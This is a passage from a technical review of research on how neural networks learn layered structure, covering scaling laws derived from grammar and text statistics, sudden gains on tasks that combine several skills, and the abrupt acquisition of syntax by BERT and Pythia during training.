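The gaps between learning steps also depend on the training objective. In some methods, a network learns to predict its own internal representation of a hidden part of the input instead of the visible symbols. Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026), in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*, proved that a clustering algorithm based on this idea can recover every level below the top from about $vm^3$ examples, apart from logarithmic factors. Once it has recovered one level, it uses those symbols as both the input and the prediction target, so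 every level is as easy to learn as the first. A neural network built on the same principle needed data proportional to $m^{2.9}$, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 to 0.4 in the exponent. This removes the large gaps between the amounts of data needed to learn successive levels. The widely spaced steps therefore depend on predicting visible tokens, as language models do, as well as on hierarchical data.

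### When the steps blur

Cagnetta and Wyart attribute the steps to three simplifications that don't hold for real text: the tree always has the same shape, all expansions are equally likely, and no group of symbols is ambiguous. Later work relaxed each of them.

Cagnetta and Kang made the probability of a symbol's kth most common expansion proportional to $k^{-(1+a)}$ at one level of the grammar. If this is the bottom level and there are as many classes as symbols, a classifier needs about $vm^{L-1}/f_k$ examples to learn an expansion with probability $f_k$. With three levels ($L = 3$), eight symbols and eight classes ($v = 8$), eight expansions per symbol ($m = 8$), two symbols per expansion and $a = 1$, the most common expansions require about 780 examples and the rarest about 50,000. If the expansions were equally likely, they would all require 4,096.

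A string in this grammar contains four bottom-level pairs, and the theory assumes that the network must recognise all of them to classify the string. The network could then classify about 18% of strings after learning the most common expansion of each symbol, 45% after learning the second most common and 63% after the third, so performance rises gradually instead of in a single jump. In experiments with convolutional networks, the error eventually fell as $P^{-a/(1+a)}$, as predicted.

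For next-token prediction, the same change spreads out every step after the first. Learning the rarest expansion takes $m^{1+a}$ times as much data as learning the most common one, while consecutive levels are a factor of $m^2$ apart in data. If $a$ is below 1, there is still a gap between finishing one level and starting the next. The gap closes at $a = 1$, and the levels overlap for larger $a$. Rare expansions also affect few predictions, so the late part of each step is shallow. The spacing between levels stays the same, which is why rule frequencies don't affect the exponent of the average loss.

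Varying the shape of the trees should blur the steps further. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) lets each symbol expand into either two or three others. A phrase can then be 8 to 27 symbols long at level 3 and 16 to 81 at level 4, so a given distance no longer corresponds to a single level.

Varying the tree also creates a new problem for the learner, which has to discover where each group begins and ends. The same three symbols could be one group, or a group of two followed by the start of another. English has similar ambiguities: in a sentence that begins "the complex houses", the third word can be a noun or a verb. Parley and colleagues showed that correlations with the label can still resolve such cases. Their theory predicts that the number of examples needed for classification is proportional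 to

$$v\,m_3\,m_2^{L-1}$$

at a fixed number of levels, where $m_2$ and $m_3$ are the numbers of two-symbol and three-symbol expansions per symbol. Convolutional networks and transformers both followed this scaling. When many strings had more than one valid label, the convolutional networks' loss levelled off at the best value that any classifier could reach.

These results make it less likely that learning level by level is an artefact of a rigid tree, but Parley and colleagues tested only classification. Every branch of their trees also has the same number of levels, whereas English clauses can be nested to different depths.

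### Tests on real text

Real text has no known tree, but we can measure its correlations. Cagnetta and Wyart treated Shakespeare's plays as a sequence of text characters and found that the correlation between two characters falls with their distance t roughly as $t^{-1.4}$. Sampling noise falls with the training set size P as $P^{-1/2}$, so the distance over which correlations are detectable should grow as $P^{1/2.8}$. A model would therefore need about seven times as much data to use a context twice as long.

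They tested this by training small transformers on text windows of various lengths. With a short window, the loss stopped improving once the dataset reached a certain size, and that size was larger for longer windows. When rescaled by the predicted amounts, the curves for different windows coincided, and the same happened with Wikipedia articles. The correlations declined gradually, without the plateaus of the artificial grammar, so the theory gives no reason to expect separate steps in the average loss.

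Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went on to predict the exponent of the average loss without assuming any grammar. They need two measurements. One is β, the rate at which correlations between tokens fall with distance. The other is γ, the rate at which the uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer:

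$$C(n) \propto n^{-\beta}, \qquad H_n - H_\infty \propto n^{-\gamma}$$

Here n is a number of tokens, and $H_n$ is the lowest possible loss for a model that uses only the last n. With P training tokens, correlations are detectable up to a distance proportional to $P^{1/(2\beta)}$. If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, the reducible loss is

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

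The random hierarchy model is a special case with $\beta = \ln m/\ln s$ and $\gamma = \ln(1/f)/\ln s$. Substituting these values gives the exponent from the previous calculation.

| Text | γ | β | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (short stories generated by AI) | 0.325 | 0.88 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.265 | 0.94 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

The loss of GPT-2-style transformers followed both predictions over most of the range the team could test. On TinyStories, ten times as much data makes the usable context 3.7 times as long and removes about a third of the reducible loss.

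This is an impressive result for a formula with no constants fitted to the loss-versus-data curve, though the test is not fully independent. Counting every possible context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ from how loss depends on context length in the network trained on the most data, then used it to predict how loss depends on data. For WikiText, they also had to choose the short-distance part of a correlation curve with two slopes. In all their experiments, the usable context reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models can take in more than 100,000.

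Several other theories derive power laws from different properties of text. Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, analysed a model that predicts each token using only the previous one. Unequal word frequencies were enough to produce a power law in the model's width, and the predicted curves closely matched results on two collections of English text. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives a scaling law from word frequencies, by way of the rate at which new words appear in a text. As with the quanta model, a correct exponent is therefore only weak evidence for the proposed mechanism.

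### Grammar without meaning

Strings in the random hierarchy model have no meaning. The rules for one symbol don't depend on its neighbours, so the grammar would allow "a walking telephone" as readily as "a walking man". Parley and colleagues suggest that a hidden symbol could also stand for an idea that people can express in several ways, in which case synonyms would share a meaning as well as a place in the grammar. That is plausible for paraphrases, but nobody has extracted such a hierarchy of ideas from a corpus and checked whether a language model learns it from the bottom up.

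Correlations over long distances may also have little to do with grammar. A name near the start of an article makes the same name more likely 500 words later because the article is still about the same person. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) reports that models can learn further structure from increasingly distant text, and suggests this is one reason language models improve with longer training sequences.

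*Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) explains the slow benefit of long contexts differently. In its theory, which also uses random grammars, a longer context mainly reduces uncertainty about which grammar the current text follows. The theory fits measurements from several language models well, with some exceptions. For example, the loss of the Qwen and Llama models kept falling at the longest contexts, where the theory predicts it will nearly level off.

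A sharper test would look at individual abilities. If usable context grows as $P^{1/(2\beta)}$, an ability that depends on tokens $n$ positions apart should appear at a dataset size proportional to $n^{2\beta}$. With the value of $\beta$ for TinyStories, doubling the distance would multiply the required dataset size by 3.4. Researchers have observed BERT learning syntax abruptly, but such results would support the theory only if constructions that span longer distances appeared later by about the predicted amount.

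## Skills built from other skills

To classify a string from a random hierarchy model, a network has to apply rules from every level of the grammar. Many other tasks require several skills. To name the capital of the country where Machu Picchu is, a language model has to recall that Machu Picchu is in Peru and that the capital of Peru is Lima. Performance on a composite task like this can improve suddenly even if the skills it requires improve gradually.

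### The product rule

Suppose a task needs k skills, each skill works on a share q of the questions, and the failures of different skills are independent. The network then succeeds on a share $q^k$ of the questions. The table gives this figure for five skills, along with the lowest and highest success rates that are possible without independence:

| Accuracy of each skill | Success if independent | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
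|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3% | 0% | 50% |
| 0.80 | 33% | 0% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 75% | 95% |

The same multiplication occurs when long answers are scored all-or-nothing, but in that case it results from the scoring method. Here it results from the task itself, because "Lima" is a single answer that can't be partly right. A researcher has to test each skill separately to see the gradual progress.

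The last two columns show how success changes when the skills don't fail independently. If every skill fails on the same hard questions, success equals q however many skills the task needs, and the sharp rise disappears. If the skills fail on different questions, success can stay at zero until each skill is more than 80% accurate. The rule also assumes that a network with all the necessary skills can combine them without learning anything more.

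### Drawing a small blue triangle

Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, looked for this effect in diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. Each image showed one object with three attributes: shape (circle or triangle), colour (red or blue) and size (large or small). The network received three binary digits, one for each attribute, instead of a text prompt. The training set covered four of the eight combinations, namely a large red circle and the three objects that differ from it in one attribute. To draw any of the other four, the network had to combine changes that it had only seen separately.

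Rough shapes and sizes appeared by the fourth pass through the training data, but the objects were mostly red until about the tenth. Around the 20th pass, the network began to draw blue objects in new combinations one attribute away from a training example. The small blue triangle, which is at least two attributes away from every training example, appeared suddenly around the 40th pass. The order was the same when the team added background colour as a fourth attribute.

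When Okawa and colleagues added the three attribute scores for the small blue triangle, progress looked smooth, but when they multiplied them, it looked sudden. They suggest that this multiplicative dependence partly explains sudden gains in large models. However, the result is partly built in, because they define accuracy on a combination as the product of the three scores. The separate scores are more informative. Colour lagged behind shape and size and held the combination back until late in training. The jump therefore came mainly from one late skill, whereas in the $q^k$ rule all the skills improve together.

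The team also offers a simple model of the timing. At each training step, a network has a chance p of learning each of n skills, independently of the others, and it never forgets one. The probability that it has all of them after t steps is

$$P(t) = \left(1-(1-p)^t\right)^n$$

With p = 1%, this gives:

| Skills needed | Steps to 10% | Steps to 50% | Steps to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
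| 5 | 99 | 203 | 385 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |

Needing more skills makes the rise start later but not go faster, as with two weights multiplied together. The rise from 10% to 90% takes about 220 steps for one skill and about 300 for ten. The formula describes an average over many training runs, but in any single run, the network gains the ability at the step when it learns the last skill.

In another experiment, the attributes were not independent in the training data. The only small objects were blue triangles, and the network drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Although the training set included both values of every attribute, the network did not learn to separate size from shape. Further training on missing combinations either failed to correct this or overwrote what the network had already learned.

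The predicted order held only partly for photographs of celebrities, where the attributes were gender, smiling and hair colour. The model improved on one unseen combination before it improved on the combinations in the training set, which the team attributes to the unequal numbers of women and men in the data.

### Abilities that prompts do not yet reveal

The same group later found that a network can learn to combine attributes before it does so correctly in response to an ordinary prompt. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then prompted the models for small blue ones. The models learned an attribute faster when it changed the image more, for instance when the red and blue contrasted more strongly. At first they tended to get the more conspicuous attribute right and the other wrong.

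The team then tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle: adjusting the network's internal activity along the directions that represent particular attributes, and exaggerating the colour values in the input. Both worked in all five runs from about 6,000 training steps, while ordinary prompts worked from about 8,000 steps in some runs and never in the others. Neither alternative method worked much before 6,000 steps, which is evidence that they revealed an ability instead of supplying it.

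The network still lacked a connection from the prompt to the ability. Park and colleagues took the module that processes the prompt from a finished network and put it into earlier checkpoints of the same run. If the finished network responded to ordinary prompts, so did the modified checkpoints, starting from about the point in training where the special methods began to work. Reading the prompt is therefore another skill the task requires, and it can be the last one the network learns.

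When a model was trained on celebrity photographs, ordinary prompts for women with hats failed throughout 2 million training steps, but adjusting the model's internal activity produced these images from about step 500,000. Tests that rely on prompts can therefore detect a capability long after it emerges, although this evidence comes from simple attributes in images.

### A random graph of skills and texts

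*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) takes the scaling laws as given, without modeling training, and derives what a lower average loss implies about skills. Its model is a graph with skills on one side and short texts on the other. Each text is linked to the k skills needed to understand it, which are drawn at random from a long list.

Understanding is tested with multiple-choice questions about each text, such as who "they" refers to in a sentence. The main assumption is that a model's average error on these questions closely tracks its reducible loss. A model's competence on a skill is the share of texts needing that skill on which it answers correctly.

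Suppose the model fails on a share θ of the texts. These failures could in principle all involve the same few skills. The random links limit how far this can go, because a text that needs one weak skill also needs k − 1 others. Arora and Goyal prove that all but a share α of the skills fail on at most βθ of their texts, provided that

$$H(\theta) < k\theta\left[\beta\alpha\log\beta + (1-\beta\alpha)\log\frac{1-\beta\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right]$$

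where $H(\theta) = -\theta\log\theta-(1-\theta)\log(1-\theta)$. The left side measures how many ways there are to choose the failed texts. The right side measures how unlikely it is that any one choice falls β times more heavily than average on a share α of the skills. When the right side is larger, almost certainly no such choice exists. For example, if the model fails on 10% of texts and each text needs eight skills, at least 80% of the skills have an error rate of 31% or less. If it fails on 5% of texts, the limit falls to 16%.

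Arora and Goyal extend this to combinations of skills by joining texts together. Two texts with k random skills each contain 2k skills, which can be grouped into k random pairs. If the share of texts the model fails on has halved, a joined text is no more likely to contain a failure than a single text was before. The model is then at least as competent on pairs of skills as it was on single skills. Under the Chinchilla law, a tenfold increase in both parameters and data roughly halves the reducible loss. Competence should therefore extend from single skills to pairs after one tenfold increase, to sets of four after the second and to sets of eight after the third.

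Most of these combinations of skills can't have been in the training data. In Arora and Goyal's illustration, there are 10,000 skills, and a model trained on 10 billion tokens is good at single skills. After three tenfold increases, it has been trained on 10 trillion tokens, but there are more than $10^{27}$ possible sets of eight skills. The skills in new texts are also drawn at random, so most of the combinations in them are unseen. A model with a low loss on new texts must therefore handle many unseen combinations correctly.

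The theory predicts that the number of skills a model can combine will grow gradually. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because, they say, performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

The argument assumes its most surprising step, that models generalise to new text, because the scaling laws already include it. The random draw of skills is also unrealistic, because a text about finance is much more likely to need arithmetic than knowledge of rhyme. Arora and Goyal allow separate groups of texts for subjects such as finance and science, but still draw skills independently within each group. In the step to combinations, two skills in a joined text may come from unrelated passages, so correct answers on both don't show that the model can use the skills together.

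*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses stricter conditions. In its model, a network can combine two skills only if it has already acquired the prerequisites of both and the training texts connect the skills through enough different pairs of concepts.

### Testing combinations in language models

In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test. They listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and the red herring, and 100 uncommon topics, such as sewing and duelling. For each question, a program picks k skills and a topic at random, and the model has to write at most k − 1 sentences about the topic, using all k skills. A language model then grades the result. The test is hard for people too. The researchers needed more than seven minutes on average to answer a question with four skills.

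Their results allow a rough check of the product rule. The table uses grades from GPT-4 and compares the rate at which a model showed all the requested skills with the predicted rate $q^k$, where $q$ is the average share of those skills that it showed.

| Skills | GPT-4: share shown | Product rule | All shown | GPT-3.5: share shown | Product rule | All shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96% | 92% | 97% | 75% | 56% | 60% |
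| 3 | 88% | 68% | 70% | 59% | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 88% | 60% | 55% | 54% | 9% | 13% |
| 5 | 86% | 47% | 38% | 51% | 3% | 16% |

The rule roughly predicts the decline, but GPT-3.5 succeeded with five skills about five times as often as the rule predicts. Perhaps some combinations were much easier than others, which would mean the failures weren't independent. The comparison is inexact because each figure comes from the best of three attempts and the two measures treat other faults in the text differently.

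Yu and colleagues also estimated how many of GPT-4's successes were new combinations. They removed the most common skills and used a public collection of web text as a stand-in for GPT-4's training data. At most 7% of the possible combinations of five skills and a topic should occur in a collection of that size, while GPT-4 earned full marks on 12%, so at least a third of its successes would be new. With six skills, the figures were 0.1% and 8%. This calculation assumes that skills occur independently in text, which they verified only for pairs. The grades also depend on the grader. LLaMA-2 gave higher marks than GPT-4 did, especially to other LLaMA-2 models.

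A follow-up shows that the product rule can fail badly. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned LLaMA-2-13B-Chat on texts that GPT-4 wrote to illustrate one skill each. On a set of skills that covered reasoning and common sense, the model's success rate with a single skill rose from 46% to 87%. The product rule would give 66% for three skills, but the model's actual success rate was 5%.

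Adding training texts that combined two or three literary and rhetorical skills raised that 5% to 37%, even though none of those texts combined the reasoning and common-sense skills in the test. Success with four skills rose from 1% to 9%, although no training text had more than three. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model had learned a general ability to combine skills, which they note goes beyond Arora and Goyal's theory. The result also means that accuracy on the component skills is not enough to predict accuracy on the composite task.

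### When one skill depends on another

In the product rule, a network can learn the skills in any order. Some skills, however, are hard to learn until a network has learned others. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) drops the quanta model's assumption that skills are independent. In its new version of multitask sparse parity, several control bits can be on at once, and the answer is the parity of all the bits that belong to the active subtasks.

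The main experiment has four component tasks, each the parity of four bits out of 64. The composite task is the parity of all 16 relevant bits. Of 40 networks with two hidden layers trained on the components and the composite in equal proportions, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. When the training data contained only the composite task, none of 40 networks learned it within 2 billion examples.

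A likely explanation is that the first layer computes the four small parities and the second combines them. The network then has to learn parities of only four inputs, which are far easier to learn than a parity of 16. Consistent with this, only 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite task, and they took much longer. But even these did better than networks trained on the composite alone, so the components must also help in some other way.

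In this task, a narrow skill depends on broad training. Michaud and colleagues suggest that something similar may partly explain why general-purpose models do so well on narrow tasks. They also call their task fairly contrived and note that self-driving cars don't have to learn from a broad collection of text.

### Frequency divided by difficulty

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, add such dependencies to the quanta model. As in the quanta model, the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to p, the share of examples on which it helps. It also depends on how far the parameters have to move and how directly the training steps point that way. The team combines these two factors into a difficulty κ, which depends on the set I of skills that the network already has:

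$$T(I) \propto \frac{\kappa(I)}{p}, \qquad \text{priority} = \frac{p}{\kappa(I)}$$

The network next learns the available skill with the highest priority. Suppose skill A helps on 2% of examples and has a difficulty of 1, while skill B helps on 4% but has a difficulty of 8. The network learns A first, although A is rarer. If learning A reduces B's difficulty to 2, B's priority quadruples.

Minniti and colleagues tested the role of frequency by training a network on 64 tasks of equal complexity, each the parity of two bits. The network tended to learn more frequent tasks earlier, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. Four other runs gave correlations between −0.63 and −0.77, so frequency explains much but not all of the learning order.

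The team then arranged the tasks in a hierarchy, which they call hierarchical sparse parity. A parent task at the top is again the parity of two bits. A child task takes its parent's answer and a new two-bit parity, and returns 0 if both are 1 and 1 otherwise. The network receives the input bits, a label for the task and the correct answer, but no information about which task is whose parent. In three runs for each setting, the team varied how often child tasks came up relative to parent tasks:

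| Frequency of child relative to parent | Child learned first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0 of 96 |
| 2 | 7 of 96 |
| 5 | 73 of 96 |

According to the priority formula, a network learns a child task before its parent when the ratio of the child's frequency to the parent's is larger than the ratio of their difficulties. These results therefore imply that most child tasks are two to five times as hard to learn directly as their parents. A network that learns the child first can't be building on a finished parent task, so it must have found a more direct way to compute the answer.

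The opposite order doesn't prove that a network reuses the parent. At a ratio of 1.1, the loss curves fit equally well whether or not the child depends on the parent. In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, after adjusting for frequency, each extra level added only about 14% to the learning time, much less than a strict prerequisite would add.

### Waiting for the last part

If a network does build a composite task from its parts, its performance should stall until it has learned the last one. Combining the two routes gives a rough formula for the onset:

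$$T_{\text{composite}} \approx \min\left(\max_i T_i + T_{\text{combine}},\; T_{\text{direct}}\right)$$

Here $T_i$ is the time to learn part $i$, $T_{\text{combine}}$ is the additional time to combine the parts, and $T_{\text{direct}}$ is the time to learn a shortcut that doesn't use them. The first route fits both the late appearance of blue in the image generators and LLaMA-2's slow start at combining skills after training on single skills.

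Minniti and colleagues observed such a stall in one run with 32 composite tasks. Each task combined a single bit of its own with a three-bit parity that it shared with seven other tasks, using the same rule as the child tasks. In the task they examined most closely, the network had learned the single bit by step 750 but did not learn the shared parity until about step 12,500. In between, the loss stayed close to half a bit.

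When the network knows only one part, its lowest possible average loss is half a bit. The known part is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it is 0, the answer is certainly 1 and the loss is zero. If it is 1, the answer depends entirely on the unknown part and the loss is one bit. Before the network knew either part, the lowest possible loss was 0.81 bits, because the answer is 1 three quarters of the time.

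However, the best possible accuracy is 75% whether the network has learned neither part or only one. A researcher who measured only accuracy would see no progress until the network had learned the second part, while the loss drops twice. If the parts were combined by parity, as in the experiment by Michaud and colleagues, even the loss on the composite task would stay flat until the network had learned both parts, as with any partly solved parity.

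The formula is harder to apply to language, where nobody has a complete list of the parts of a task. As a step toward language, Minniti and colleagues studied a transformer that writes numbers in English words. They extracted candidate skills from its checkpoints, and the less frequent ones tended to appear later. But number names follow a short, known procedure, and the team has not applied the method to ordinary text.

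Shortcuts are also likely to be common in language. A model could name Paris as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands without using any knowledge of France, because the tower and the city appear together so often. Language-model checkpoints tend to show component tasks being learned before composite ones. If a model succeeds at a composite task while still failing one of its parts, that is a sign that it has found a shortcut.

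## How BERT acquires syntax during pretraining

English grammar is one of the few latent structures in real text that linguists have already described in detail, so researchers can check when a language model acquires it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) did this for BERT in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, then interfered with training to test whether BERT could learn grammar without first developing attention patterns that follow it.

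BERT is a masked language model. Training hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and BERT predicts them from the words on both sides. Autoregressive models, such as GPT-2 and Pythia, use only the preceding words. Chen and colleagues trained the standard 12-layer BERT on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds, using about 131,000 tokens per step.

### Scoring attention and judgement

A dependency parse links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. In "the old dog chased cats", *the* and *old* depend on *dog*, while *dog* and *cats* depend on *chased*. BERT's training data contain no such links, but by 2019 researchers had found that some attention heads in the trained model follow them, with different heads specialising in different types of link. Chen and colleagues call this pattern syntactic attention structure.

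To measure it, they treat each attention head as a simple parser. If $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head h gives to word j when processing word i, the head's guess at the parent of word i is the word with the largest weight in either direction:

$$\text{guess}_h(i)=\arg\max_{j\neq i}\ \max\left(A^h_{ij},\,A^h_{ji}\right)$$

For each type of link R, such as adjective to noun, they use the head that guesses best. If head h finds the right parent for $c_h(R)$ words, and the text has W words with a parent, the unlabelled attachment score is

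$$\text{UAS}=\frac{1}{W}\sum_R \max_h c_h(R)$$

Chen and colleagues computed this score on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. The score overstates how well the model parses, because choosing the right attention head requires knowing the type of link in advance.

Chen and colleagues tested grammatical judgement with *BLiMP* (2019), a collection of 67,000 pairs of English sentences. A program generated the pairs from templates, and the sentences in each pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. BERT doesn't directly assign a probability to a whole sentence, so they hid each token in turn and summed the log probabilities BERT gave to the hidden tokens.

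BLiMP covers 67 contrasts, but *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) criticises its sentences as often implausible and too similar in structure. A model that scores high may not do as well on the variety of ordinary text.

### Two breaks within one drop in the loss

With every seed, BERT's loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens. The attachment score rose sharply in a brief window at the start of this drop, then levelled off. The loss kept falling, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise steeply, reaching 74% by step 100,000. Chen and colleagues call the starts of these two rises the structure onset and the capabilities onset. The model's average score on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks that require some further training, also jumped at the structure onset. Accuracy on some types of BLiMP pair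 fell at that point before it improved.

They located each break by finding where a score f accelerated most:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t\ \Big([f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)]\Big)$$

Here Δ is a fixed number of steps, for example 5,000. If a score rose from 10% to 12% over one interval and then to 35% over the next, the acceleration at the middle point would be 23 − 2 = 21 percentage points. The formula returns a break for any curve, even a smooth one, so evidence that a change was sudden has to come from the curves themselves.

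Chen and colleagues checked whether their scoring had created the jumps. They replaced the attachment score with the average attention weight on linked words, and BLiMP accuracy with the relative probability of the acceptable sentence. Both jumps remained. They also remained when the horizontal axis showed how far the weights had moved instead of the number of training steps, so suddenly larger weight updates do not explain them.

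The complexity of the model's internal activity also changed. Chen and colleagues estimated the activity's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies from one text to another. The method compares each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In $d$ dimensions, a share $2^{-d}$ of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, which is half the points on a line and an eighth in three dimensions.

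The intrinsic dimension fell during most of training, and did so steeply just before the structure onset, but rose between the two onsets. A second measure, based on the size of the loss gradient, rose sharply over the same period. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a short memorisation phase in which the model rapidly takes in information. The measurements fit that interpretation but don't show whether the model memorised anything or, if it did, what.

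### Penalising syntactic attention

To test whether syntactic attention matters for learning grammar, Chen and colleagues added a term to the loss:

$$L=L_{\text{BERT}}+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\left(\max_h A^h_{ij}+\max_h A^h_{ji}\right)$$

The sum covers every pair of words that a parsing program linked, and h runs over all heads in all layers. A positive λ penalises attention along the links, and a negative λ rewards it. Because the formula uses the largest weight that any head gives each link, the penalty is small only if every head gives the links low weights, but one head per link is enough for the reward.

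The table shows the averages over three seeds. The loss in the table leaves out the added term.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 | GLUE at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 74% | 75% |
| Penalty throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 67% | 62% |
| Penalty for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 75% | 76% |
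| Reward throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 74% | 77% |

With the penalty on throughout training, neither onset clearly appeared, and BLiMP accuracy stayed well below normal. The loss still had a break, but much earlier, at around 6,000 steps. Chen and colleagues attribute this break to an alternative strategy that relies on the wider context instead of nearby syntax. In their tests, the model improved first on the longest passages and later on shorter ones. Normal BERT improved at all lengths at about the same time, although its checkpoints may have been too far apart to show an order.

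Removing the penalty after 3,000 steps made the structure onset earlier and the rise in the attachment score larger. The model was slightly ahead of normal BERT at 100,000 steps, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant by 300,000. Keeping the penalty for longer delayed and weakened the rise, and eventually eliminated it. Removing the penalty during the break, at around 6,000 steps, left the model worse on every measure than removing it earlier or later. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention competes with the alternative strategy, and that a model that has fully adopted the alternative does not make the usual jump in syntactic attention.

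The reward helped at first but made the loss much worse later, presumably because heads that must keep following syntactic links are less available for other functions.

### Is syntactic attention the cause?

The penalty seems to harm mainly BERT's grammar, rather than making it worse at everything. In the table, the penalised model after 300,000 steps had almost the same loss as normal BERT after 100,000 (1.76 and 1.77) and almost the same GLUE score (0.73 and 0.74), but its BLiMP accuracy was 62%, compared with 74%. The standard error on the 62% is five percentage points, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

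It is harder to show that the damage comes from losing syntax in particular. Many dependency links in English join neighbouring words, so the penalty also discourages attention to nearby words in general. In the penalised model, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. This alone could lower BLiMP scores, since many BLiMP contrasts, such as "this sketch" and "this sketches", depend on adjacent words. A good control would apply an equal penalty to unlinked words at the same distances.

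Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may affect something closely associated with syntactic attention. But they point out that whenever they shifted the structure onset, the capabilities onset still came after it. This is stronger evidence for their account than the order in a single normal run, where two unrelated abilities could happen to appear one after the other.

Calling syntactic attention "necessary" is too strong for grammar as a whole. The penalised models scored above chance on BLiMP, so they had some other way of judging many pairs. More syntactic attention also doesn't necessarily mean better grammar. Across 25 public BERT models that differed only in seed, the attachment score had no significant correlation with BLiMP accuracy or loss, perhaps because a model needs only a certain amount of syntactic attention and gains nothing from more. This explanation fits the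 rewarded runs, where the capabilities onset came before the attachment score had levelled off.

### The amount of data

*Attention Head Specialization* presents evidence that syntactic attention also appears sharply as the dataset grows. It uses a four-layer version of BERT, trained repeatedly on fixed sets of 1,000 to 60,000 short passages. With small sets, the model began to overfit early and never developed the attention pattern. The pattern required about the same amount of data for each of the four most common types of link.

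The paper pairs these experiments with a solvable model, in which attention heads have to find the one informative token in a sequence of noise. When the weights are near zero, the network is at a saddle point. Let C measure how sharply the loss curves downwards there in the direction of the informative feature. If the network always receives new examples, the time before a head specialises is proportional to 1/C. If it has only N examples, each token is a list of D numbers, and training includes a penalty of strength μ on large weights, a head specialises only when

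$$\frac{N}{D}>\frac{\mu}{C}$$

A feature with a larger C therefore takes less time and less data to learn. This result assumes a very large D and a strong weight penalty, and it covers only the first feature the network learns. It gives a reason to expect an onset as either training time or data increases, but it can't predict BERT's thresholds.

### Grammar in autoregressive models

Researchers had studied the order in which BERT-like models learn before Chen and colleagues' work. *Probing Across Time* (2021) used simple probes to test what information could be read from the internal activity of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, at checkpoints during training. RoBERTa did well on most linguistic tests early in training, while more complex tasks took longer. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) used BLiMP to follow models that predict the next word. These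 models learned grammatical phenomena in similar orders. At first they behaved as if the order of the preceding words hardly mattered, then they relied on short word sequences, and later they became more sensitive to sentence structure.

*Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) reports the closest counterpart to the BERT experiment. In Pythia models with 70 to 410 million parameters, the attachment score jumped at around 512 million tokens, and BLiMP accuracy rose suddenly right after. The order was less clear in small GPT-2 models. Their BLiMP accuracy was already rising after 4 million tokens, paused at 32 to 64 million, around when the attachment score jumped, and then rose again.

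Aoyama and Wilcox also penalised syntactic attention in two-layer GPT-2 models. The attachment score ended up near zero, and BLiMP accuracy fell as the penalty increased. The effect therefore extends beyond masked language models, but the same objection about nearby words applies to their penalty.

Accuracy rose steeply in a narrower test. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studied the choice between *is* and *are* after phrases such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet". The tests covered ten seeds of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and one model with a billion parameters. Up to step 512, no model got more than 2% of the pairs right. By step 2,000, the median for the ten seeds was 96.9%.

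The scoring probably makes this rise look steeper. A model must get both sentences in a pair right, and the early checkpoints always chose the singular verb. Their sensitivity to the subject could have grown for some time before it was strong enough to overcome that preference.

The mechanism kept changing after the models had learned agreement. In the billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried information about the subject early in training, but a different head did so later. The group of neurons involved also tended to shrink. The heads that matter when an ability appears may therefore matter much less in the finished model.

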